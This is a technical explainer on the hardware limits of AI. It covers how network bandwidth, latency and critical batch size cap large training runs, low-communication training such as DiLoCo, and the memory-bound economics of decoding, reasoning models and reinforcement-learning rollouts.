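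Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains several alternative sets of weights ("experts") and each token uses only one or a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, and the tokens travel to them. Traffic grows with the number of layers and tokens, but it hardly grows once the experts are spread over more than a few chips, because a token that uses one expert per layer can move at most once between layers. Each expert processes only a fraction of the batch, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. The formula assumes that every token uses one expert and that all experts are equally busy, but real models often depart from both assumptions.

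Each method of parallelism becomes inefficient if pushed too far, so large runs combine several. If network traffic were the only concern, the best plan for a very large cluster would be to increase tensor parallelism in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, and data and pipeline parallelism each in proportion to the fourth root.

### The critical batch size

Developers could enlarge the batch whenever they add chips, which would give every copy of the model and every pipeline stage more work.

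The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More tokens make the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, further tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation by McCandlish and colleagues from 2018:

progress per step = (maximum progress per step) / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the maximum possible progress. A batch four times as large makes 80% of the maximum, so four times the computation yields only 1.6 times the progress. Far below the critical size, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress.

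The critical batch size rises as models improve, because a better model makes smaller errors and needs more data to detect them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, which gives about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They call the evidence weak, and other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a formula by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that would give about 100 million tokens for the same run. DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million in a much smaller run, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which may tolerate larger batches, and a developer can choose a batch above the critical size and accept some waste.

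### Two limits on a three-month run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how large a training run can be if it has to finish in three months. They find that beyond a certain size, limited bandwidth leaves chips idle for a growing share of the time. Latency sets a much higher limit, which adding more chips cannot overcome.

The latency limit is easier to derive. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data, a model with N weights should train on about 20N tokens. With b tokens per batch, this takes 20N/b steps. The steps have to happen one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. In a run of length t, a step can therefore last at most tb/(20N).

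Within a step, the data passes forwards and backwards through all L layers, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, so there are 4L multiplications in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is. About half of this is a minimum that they measured on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and the rest allows for delays in the network. The run is therefore possible only if

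4L × (9 microseconds) ≤ tb/(20N)

With 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months, the largest possible model has about 360 trillion weights. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 120N² in total, which comes to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. (With 100 layers, the figure that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the result is slightly higher but rounds to the same number.)

The bandwidth limit depends on how finely developers can divide the work before chips have to wait for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one unit. To avoid waiting for the network between servers, each unit needs a block of weights at least 26,400 numbers on a side. To avoid waiting for its own memory, it needs to process at least 591 tokens at a time. These two minimums determine how many servers can work efficiently on a given model.

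The number of servers that can work efficiently grows in proportion to the number of weights, if the batch size and the number of layers grow at about the same rate. But training compute grows with the square of the number of weights, so beyond a certain model size, too few servers can work efficiently to finish training in three months. The formula puts that size at about 13 trillion weights, which takes 2.4 million H100s and 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

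The paper's more detailed simulation also gives a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the H100, defined as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. (The abstract rounds the two limits to 10²⁸ and 10³¹.) Larger runs are possible, but they use the chips less efficiently. If a developer combines three methods of parallelism, utilisation beyond the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do about four times as much work. At the latency limit, adding chips does not increase the amount of work done.

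In the simulation, the bandwidth limit for the older A100 is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, higher than for the H100. The H100 has about three times the A100's peak arithmetic speed, but its memory and network bandwidth grew less, so it needs larger pieces of work to stay busy. Utilisation can therefore start to fall at a smaller training run on a chip with more FLOP/s per dollar.

Both limits are sensitive to the assumptions. The first three rows of the table and the latency figures in the other rows follow from the formulas. The remaining bandwidth figures come from the simulation.

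| Change | Bandwidth limit | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| The run lasts twice as long | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |
| The batch is twice as large, with the same number of layers | 4 times higher | 4 times higher |
| Ten times as many training tokens per weight | 10 times lower | 10 times lower |
| All latencies are ten times lower | 5 times higher | 100 times higher |
| All chips communicate at NVLink speed | 20 times higher | unchanged |
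| Lower latencies and NVLink speed together | 2,500 times higher | 100 times higher |

The third row matters because many developers train smaller models on more data than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, to make them cheaper to run. This lowers both limits. Longer runs would raise the limits, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the end.

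The critical batch size could affect the limit most. With the formula by Zhang and colleagues, utilisation starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. An even faster growth rate, reported by DeepSeek researchers in 2024, raises the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The bandwidth limit is therefore uncertain by at least two orders of magnitude, mainly because little research has been published on how large batches can become.

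NVIDIA now sells racks in which NVLink joins 72 chips instead of eight. If each chip has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the same 50 GB/s external connection, treating the rack as one unit in the same formula puts the bandwidth limit at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times higher than for H100 servers. This rough calculation suggests that larger groups of closely linked chips can more than make up for the growing imbalance within each chip.

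### How close current runs are

Training Grok 4 took about a fortieth of the compute at which bandwidth begins to limit training on H100 servers, and about 1/40,000 of the latency limit. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027, a little over two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029. Developers no longer disclose their training compute, so some unpublished run may already be several times larger than Grok 4's.

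Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger expansions require new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. Longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop increasing.

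Few developers publish utilisation figures for their largest runs, so the best detailed evidence is already two years old. In 2024, Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B at 38% to 43% of peak arithmetic speed on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. When Meta doubled the number of chips and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Some drop is expected when the same batch is split among more chips, but at this scale it was small.

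Even a single chip runs below its peak speed, so at a utilisation of about 40%, the links between chips account for at most part of the shortfall. The bandwidth limit refers to the loss relative to what a single chip can sustain. In Meta's figures, most of the gap to peak speed was already present at 8,192 chips, but the figures don't separate the effect of the links from other causes.

### Training with less communication

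The calculations so far assume that all copies of the model exchange gradients at every step, but developers could relax this requirement. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the total change in their weights and apply it to a shared model, from which they all continue. With 500 local steps between exchanges, traffic between sites falls 500-fold.

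Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews how well this works. The original experiments found only a small loss in performance with up to 500 local steps, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result, though nobody has tested the method near this scale. More local steps also make the result worse because, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, the copies drift further apart between exchanges, so their average is a poorer guide to how the shared model should change.

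In the original method, the sites send the whole model at once, so they briefly need a fast connection. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and compresses each number to 4 bits. According to Epoch AI, the sites then need about 100 times less bandwidth than with ordinary data parallelism.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, also removed the need for all sites to keep the same pace. They divided the chips into eight groups, which train independently and send parts of the model to a central coordinator. If one group fails or falls behind, the others carry on. A model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% across a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1% with ordinary training. On image benchmarks it scored 58.8%, against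 58.7% with ordinary training. Results were also comparable for a model with 9 billion weights, the largest they tried. These models are small by current standards, so the experiments don't show whether the method works as well for models a hundred times larger.

The same paper addresses hardware failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out of their calculation. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, as many as the bandwidth limit for H100s involves, a chip would fail every 13 seconds. Ordinary training would then spend only 40% of the time on useful work, even if it could continue without the broken chips. Eight independent groups would manage 80%. With 600,000 chips, ordinary training would already be down to 69%. If the assumed failure rate is realistic, failures would slow down a conventional run well before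 the links did. (The real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions.)

The most extreme test of these methods is training over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, naive data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. Yet the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet by using 100 local steps between exchanges and 8-bit compression. Its sites typically computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged results for 7 minutes, so communication took about 16% of the time. Other groups have split the model's layers among sites. This becomes easier as models grow, because the arithmetic grows with the square of the layers' width, while the traffic grows only in proportion to the width.

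Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to stop training runs over the internet from growing much larger, although many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination. The bigger obstacle is getting enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and the largest active network had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre.

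Large companies can use the same techniques over far better connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies of the model, but the chips that share one copy still need fast links because they exchange partial results in every layer. It also doesn't automatically raise the latency limit, because each site still has to run its local steps in sequence. The number of steps falls only if all sites together can process more tokens per step than the critical batch size would allow in ordinary training, without losing too much performance.

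### The limit on pretraining today

At present, arithmetic is the main hardware limit on pretraining. A developer who buys twice as many chips, with links to match, can do nearly twice as much training in the same time. FLOP price-performance is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of pretraining, provided that the price includes the links and that one uses achieved instead of peak FLOP/s. (It is a worse guide to reinforcement learning, where much of the cost lies in generating text.)

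In a three-month training run on clusters of H100 servers, interconnect and memory bandwidth would limit how much of the computing power it has bought a developer can use above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For racks of 72 chips, the threshold is probably closer to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and larger batches could raise it further.

Other constraints could limit training at a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast, estimates that the single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts then under discussion for 2030 could power training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The latency limit is even less likely to matter soon, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of that limit, would have cost about a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices.

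## What limits a model as it generates text

A chip well suited to training can be badly suited to decode, because decode does far less arithmetic for each byte it reads. The size of the mismatch depends on how many users the operator serves at once, how long their texts are, and how fast each user expects an answer.

### The cost of one decode step

In one decode step, the chips produce one new token for every user in the batch. They have to read the model's weights and every user's KV cache, do the arithmetic, and combine their partial results. As in the roofline model, only the slower of reading and arithmetic counts. Communication comes on top, because a chip that is waiting for another chip's results can usually do neither. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses a model of this form:

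step time = the larger of (bytes read / memory bandwidth) and (FLOP / peak FLOP/s), plus communication time

At each step, the chips read the weights and the KV caches from memory. One read of the weights serves the whole batch, but each user's text has its own cache, which the chips must read separately. Doubling the number of users therefore doubles the cache traffic and leaves the weight traffic unchanged.

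The cache exists because each layer of the model compares the new token with all earlier ones, an operation called attention. For every earlier token, the layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in each of several parallel "KV heads". The cache for one token therefore takes up

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) identified the repeated loading of keys and values as the reason generation was slow while training was fast.

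### Fifty users with long texts

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. *I/O for LLM Inference* (Chowdhury, 2026) lists it as having 80 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each. With 16-bit numbers, the cache for one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A user with 32,768 tokens of context needs 10.7 GB, and 50 such users need 537 GB. The weights, at 8 bits each, add only 70 GB.

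Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, just enough for the total of 607 GB. Their combined bandwidth is 26.8 TB/s, so reading all 607 GB once takes 22.6 milliseconds, which limits each user to at most 44 tokens per second.

The arithmetic takes much less time. Two operations per weight for each of 50 users come to 7 trillion FLOP. In attention, eight "query heads" share each KV head, so every cached number takes part in eight multiplications and eight additions. That is 16 FLOP for two bytes, or 8 FLOP per byte, and adds 4.3 trillion FLOP. At their 8-bit peak, the chips could do all of this in 0.7 milliseconds, about 3% of the step. (If attention runs at 16 bits, the share is 4%.)

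A larger batch would hardly change this, even with unlimited memory. Each additional user adds 10.7 GB of memory traffic and 226 billion FLOP, so the arithmetic intensity can't exceed 21 FLOP per byte, while an H100 needs 590 at 8 bits to use its full compute. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows more generally that when users don't share a cache, intensity approaches a ceiling as the batch grows, and that this ceiling is lower for longer contexts.

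The 22.6-millisecond figure is a lower bound. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains only 75% of its listed bandwidth, which would raise the reading time to 30 milliseconds. He estimates that delays in communication and in starting each operation would add about 4 milliseconds. Each user would then get about 29 tokens per second.

### Shorter texts and larger batches

The table shows the same calculation for shorter contexts. The calculation leaves out communication, and the last column uses Erdil's rental price of $2 per hour for each H100.

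| Users | Context per user (tokens) | Step time | Tokens per second per user | Arithmetic as share of step | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32,768 | 22.6 ms | 44 | 3% | $2.01 |
| 50 | 8,192 | 7.6 ms | 131 | 7% | $0.68 |
| 50 | 512 | 2.9 ms | 342 | 15% | $0.26 |
| 500 | 512 | 5.7 ms | 174 | 78% | $0.05 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 8.9 ms | 112 | 100% | $0.04 |

Shortening the context removes most of the cache traffic, but 50 users are still too few to keep the arithmetic units busy while the chips read the weights. With about 1,000 users, the workload becomes compute-bound, provided the contexts are short. Above roughly 730 tokens, reading each additional user's cache takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic, so no batch is large enough to make the workload compute-bound.

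The cost per token varies 50-fold across the table, although the chips and their FLOP/s per dollar are the same in every row, so the cost of generating a token can't be worked out from the price of arithmetic alone.

Memory capacity can also limit batch size. In Chowdhury's example of Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on two H100s, the weights leave room for only about seven users per chip, at 4,096 tokens each.

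Measurements on an H100 agree with this picture. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights at increasing batch sizes. With OPT-2.7B, going from 1 to 256 users raised total output only 34-fold. At the largest batches, attention used more than 90% of the achievable memory bandwidth and less than 4% of the chip's peak 32-bit arithmetic. This suggests that memory bandwidth caused the plateau, although earlier work had often attributed such plateaus to arithmetic. These are small, older models in which every query head has its own keys and values, so their caches are unusually large for their size. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) adds that longer contexts, as well as larger batches, cause this saturation.

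Erdil reaches a similar conclusion for larger models. When attention accounts for most of the memory traffic, its arithmetic intensity depends almost entirely on how many query heads share each KV head. That number is between 4 and 12 in the Llama and Mistral models he considers, and he concludes that memory bandwidth always limits them at long contexts. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception. It compresses its cache and does more arithmetic as a result, so its attention can become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

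### Why mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens use different experts. Suppose that each token uses one in s experts, chosen at random. In a batch of b tokens, an expert then remains unused with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, so Erdil estimates that the chips read

share of expert weights read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so s is 32. A single token needs 3% of the expert weights, while a batch of 32 tokens needs 64%. Batching therefore cuts the weight traffic per token by only about a third, compared with 97% in a dense model.

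When a batch has more than about a hundred tokens, the chips read nearly all the experts in every step, so adding users barely increases the amount of weight data read. But each expert still processes only one token in 32. At short contexts, an H100 needs a batch of about 295 tokens to balance arithmetic and memory for a dense model with 8-bit weights, and about 9,400 for the experts of a model like this. These figures are approximate because real models don't choose experts at random, but they suggest that operators with many users can run such models much more cheaply than operators with few.

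### How fast a single user's answer can arrive

An operator can speed up a single sequence with tensor parallelism, because each chip then has fewer weights to read. But combining the partial results takes longer as the number of chips grows. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, which leaves out the arithmetic and the KV cache, the time per token on n chips is

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + weight bytes / (n × memory bandwidth)

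The 4 is the number of multiplications that must run in sequence in each layer. About √n chips combine each result by passing their sums around a ring twice, at one microsecond per hop.

Communication time grows with the number of chips while the time spent reading weights from memory shrinks, so beyond some number of chips, adding more slows generation. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, the fastest arrangement is 26 H100s, which produce 234 tokens per second. Each token then takes 2.6 milliseconds of communication and 1.6 milliseconds of reading.

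For large models, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to the cube root of the time one chip needs to read the weights. Doubling memory bandwidth therefore cuts the time per token by only about 20%, while halving the delay per hop would cut it by about 37%. Erdil concludes that at short contexts, delay in the links limits speed more than memory bandwidth does.

Erdil's model also predicts that the time per token grows with the square root of a language model's size if the number of layers grows with the fourth root, as it roughly does in some families of language models. Erdil compares this with results from *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), where the best times for Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Applied to the smallest model's time, the square-root rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.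 The agreement is partly luck, since Erdil notes that several effects he leaves out seem to cancel.

Memory bandwidth alone does not explain the speed of Groq's service either. Groq's chips keep the weights in on-chip memory, and each has up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, yet the service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis, 2025), an NVIDIA study of theoretical limits, finds that high memory bandwidth is wasted unless the delay for each exchange between chips is around one microsecond. In Erdil's more detailed model, an exchange on H100s takes at least 6.8 microseconds.

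This more detailed model gives Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights a top speed of 152 tokens per second on H100s, 132 on A100s and 105 on V100s, the generation before the A100. From the V100 to the H100, peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold and memory bandwidth almost fourfold, but the model's top speed rose only 45%.

### What speed costs

Running at top speed is expensive because few users can share the chips. If 24 H100s serve one person at 152 tokens per second, renting them alone costs about $88 per million tokens. Slower setups use fewer chips for each copy of the model and share them among many users.

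Erdil's full model finds the cheapest arrangement at each speed. To choose among these speeds, the operator has to decide how much speed is worth. Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to some power of the speed at which it arrives, and finds that a power of about 3 fits what companies offered in 2024. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, the best choice is then 8 chips with a batch of 127, which gives each user 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens. If customers cared more about speed, with a power of 4, the best choice would be 13 chips, giving 83 tokens per second at $0.70, which is 20% faster and costs 35% more per token.

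At the second setting, the chips do only about 17% of the arithmetic that Erdil thinks they could sustain. He expects prefill to reach 50% or more, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. Erdil says OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o had about this ratio.

Slowing down saves much less at long contexts. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, has a cache of about 360 KB per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. At Erdil's rental price, this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that cost.

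The leading provider of Llama 3 70B did better than the model allows for ordinary decoding, although the model is a theoretical best case for H100s and real services should do somewhat worse. Erdil attributes this to a technique such as speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

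In the 70-billion-weight example, processing a new input of 32,768 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The eight H100s would need at least 0.38 seconds for this computation at their 8-bit peak, but only 2.6 milliseconds to read the weights once. Prefill is therefore compute-bound by a wide margin, and FLOP per dollar is a good guide to its cost.

If the same chips also do the decoding, the two phases interfere with each other. Processing the new input all at once takes as long as about 17 decode steps, and the 50 other users have to wait. Operators can avoid the interruption by splitting the input into pieces and adding one piece to each decode step, or by running the two phases on different machines.

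Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that prefill and decode often run on different servers. This lets operators choose the batch size for each phase separately, and they could also buy chips with more arithmetic for prefill and chips with more bandwidth for decode. They then have to send each user's cache from the prefill servers to the decode servers. In the example, the cache is 10.7 GB, which takes about 27 milliseconds to send if each of the eight chips sends its share at 50 GB/s. That is short compared with the prefill.

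### When serving as a whole is compute-bound

Running both phases on the same chips also has an advantage, because prefill can use the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. In *NanoFlow*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes arithmetic, not memory, the limit on serving most common models and workloads. For Llama 2 70B on eight A100s, with 2,048 input and output tokens in each step, they estimated that the arithmetic for one step takes 114 milliseconds, the memory traffic 45 and the communication 31. Their measured times for most individual operations were close to the estimates.

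Attention during decode was still memory-bound: its memory traffic took 29 milliseconds and its arithmetic took 1.5 milliseconds. But the large matrix multiplications took much longer than attention, and they were compute-bound because each step processed so many tokens. The contexts were also short. If the batch contained about 1,000 users, as Zhu and colleagues suggest it could, the 462 GB of cache traffic corresponds to about 1,400 tokens per user.

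In practice, three systems widely used at the time reached only 22% to 38% of the best throughput this analysis allows, because they ran operations one after another and left the arithmetic units idle during attention and communication. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into smaller pieces, so that one piece could use the arithmetic units while another used memory or the links. This raised throughput on Llama 2 70B to 68.5% of the optimum, on average 1.9 times that of the existing systems.

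Recasens and colleagues found the opposite on their H100, where decode took up at least 95% of the time, but they worked with smaller models and larger caches. The two results are compatible because decode's share of the time depends on how much input the chips process for each token of output.

In the 50-user example, the arithmetic units are idle for almost 22 of the 22.6 milliseconds in each step. In that time they could process roughly 2,000 input tokens, or 40 for every output token. Serving would therefore be compute-bound overall if users submitted long documents and wanted short summaries, provided that the software overlapped prefill with generation perfectly. If users submit short questions and the model writes long answers, there isn't enough prefill to keep the arithmetic units busy.

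### The case for different hardware

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that the main hardware problems in running language models are memory and interconnect rather than compute. (Patterson also co-developed the roofline model.) They point out that no GPU or Google TPU has yet been designed solely for running language models. Manufacturers have mostly scaled down their training systems instead, which suits prefill but not decode.

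They list six trends that make models harder to run: mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models, images and video, long contexts, retrieving documents to add to the input, and diffusion models. They say the first five mainly increase the demand for memory capacity and bandwidth, while diffusion models, which generate all tokens at once and then refine them, mainly need more arithmetic.

Their data suggest that the memory problem is getting worse:

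- **Bandwidth.** From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. Language models don't use 64-bit numbers, but the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 16 bits imply an even wider gap.
- **Price.** HBM became 1.35 times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The source is a Citi report from 2024, so the figure for 2025 was presumably a forecast. The price of ordinary DRAM roughly halved between 2022 and 2025 on both measures, before all memory prices surged in 2026.
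- **Density.** Memory chips used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years. The current quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research. The first is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4, and have the same read bandwidth. But flash wears out when chips write to it often, and each read takes microseconds to begin, so it could store weights or a rarely changing collection of documents, but not a KV cache that grows with every token. In the 50-user example, the cache accounts for 88% of the traffic, so flash would do little for speed. It would help more with very large mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of capacity for weights.

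Another proposal is to place processors close to the memory but on separate pieces of silicon. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting processors on the memory chips themselves would give five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software would then have to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. Ma and Patterson consider this impractical for large models in data centres.

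They also suggest stacking memory and processor vertically, which allows many more connections between the two than fit along a chip's edge. A version that reuses the existing HBM design would match HBM's bandwidth at a half to a third of the power, while a custom design could raise the bandwidth as well. Stacked chips are hard to cool, and one suggested remedy is to run the processor more slowly. This lowers its peak FLOP/s, but decode uses so little of the peak that the loss would hardly matter.

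Ma and Patterson's last proposal is to design links for low latency, even if that reduces bandwidth somewhat. Training needs high-bandwidth networks because it sends large blocks of data, but decode sends small messages very often. Network layouts with fewer hops would shorten the delays, as would switches that add up partial results on the way. Erdil similarly finds that halving the delay per hop would speed up generation for a single user more than doubling the memory bandwidth would. Ma and Patterson don't test any of their four ideas on a complete system, so it's still unknown how much each would lower the cost of a token.

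## Reasoning models and agents shift computing towards generation

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain consists of ordinary tokens, so the chips have to produce it by decode. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily with the computation used for reinforcement learning, which taught the model to reason, and with the computation used to think about each problem. The paper's charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 exam on average, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

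Researchers call the second method inference-time scaling. It gives developers another way to turn hardware into capability besides larger training runs. However, it relies on decode, which uses only a small part of a chip's arithmetic capacity unless the batch is large.

The number of tokens needed for a given accuracy can vary between models. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI data, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with 5 million. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much either would gain from a larger token budget.

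### Longer answers and longer inputs

Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on maths problems and saw its average response grow from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 training steps. A response ten times as long takes ten times as many decode steps, and if the prompt is short, each step rereads a KV cache that is on average ten times as long. The cache traffic per answer therefore grows about a hundredfold.

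*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports outputs of up to 96,000 tokens in reasoning tasks at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models. In Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 96,000-token output would take 31 GB.

Data on everyday use come mostly from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Two blog posts summarise OpenRouter's study of its traffic. Antoine Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* reports that the average prompt grew roughly fourfold, and aieliteworld's *The 100T Token Reality Check* (2025) reports that output tokens tripled. Epoch AI cites the same study for an average of about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens per request. It puts the average input for coding agents at around 25,000 tokens.

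Agents are one reason inputs are growing. An agent issues a command, reads the result and continues, often for many turns. Every result it reads requires more prefill, which is compute-bound, so the growth of agents adds to the demand for compute as well as memory bandwidth.

### Generation inside training

With reinforcement learning, the limits of decode also apply to training. Each round starts with the rollout, in which the model generates attempts at a batch of problems. A program or another model then scores the attempts, for example by running tests on code. The chips update the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the next rollout uses the new weights. In GRPO, the most widely used method, the model typically makes 8 to 16 attempts at each problem, and the update depends on how each one scored relative to the others.

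The update resembles pretraining, because the attempts already exist and the chips can process many tokens at once, but the rollout is mostly decode.

Several groups have measured how much time the rollout takes. He and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, and Qin and colleagues studied three production workloads. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model as a software agent and used four times as many GPUs for the rollout as for the update.

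| Measured by | Model and task | Rollout's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, maths | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, code | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, three workloads | 50% to 76% |
| Zhu, Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, software agent | 82% |

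The three Qwen3-14B workloads are requests with images (50%), competition maths (66%) and a mix of tasks (76%). All four papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, so the researchers had some reason to pick workloads where rollouts are slow. Still, the shares are high across several companies and types of chip. He et al. found that the share exceeded 95% when they allowed attempts of 32,000 tokens or more.

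The rollout takes a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. By the usual count, generating a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so the rollout does about a quarter of the arithmetic. For Kimi-K2, the rollout took 87% of the time and the update took 10%. If the same chips did both and the update used every token, they did arithmetic about 26 times as fast during the update as during the rollout. Under the same assumptions, the ratio for Qwen2-VL-72B is about six. A forecast that measures reinforcement learning in FLOP therefore understates how much chip time it needs.

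Memory bandwidth explains only part of this gap, because many chips sit idle towards the end of a rollout. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the median request took 5 seconds, but the slowest 1% took 86 seconds or more. Each rollout's duration depended almost entirely on its longest request. Even a scheduler given the length of every answer in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time.

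Developers can let the update start before all attempts are complete, but the model then learns from attempts by slightly older versions of itself. They can also stop the longest attempts early. Gholipour and colleagues stopped them after enough attempts at the same problem had finished, and moved other attempts between chips during generation. Together, these changes cut rollout time by 24% to 34%, with comparable or higher final scores.

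How much this matters for training as a whole depends on how much compute reinforcement learning now uses. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported on an Epoch AI analysis from May 2025, when the reasoning phase of training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. That amount was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate it would catch up with the total training compute of leading models in 2026. Developers now rarely disclose these figures, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

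### How developers divide their chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and running models for users. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, most of which went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

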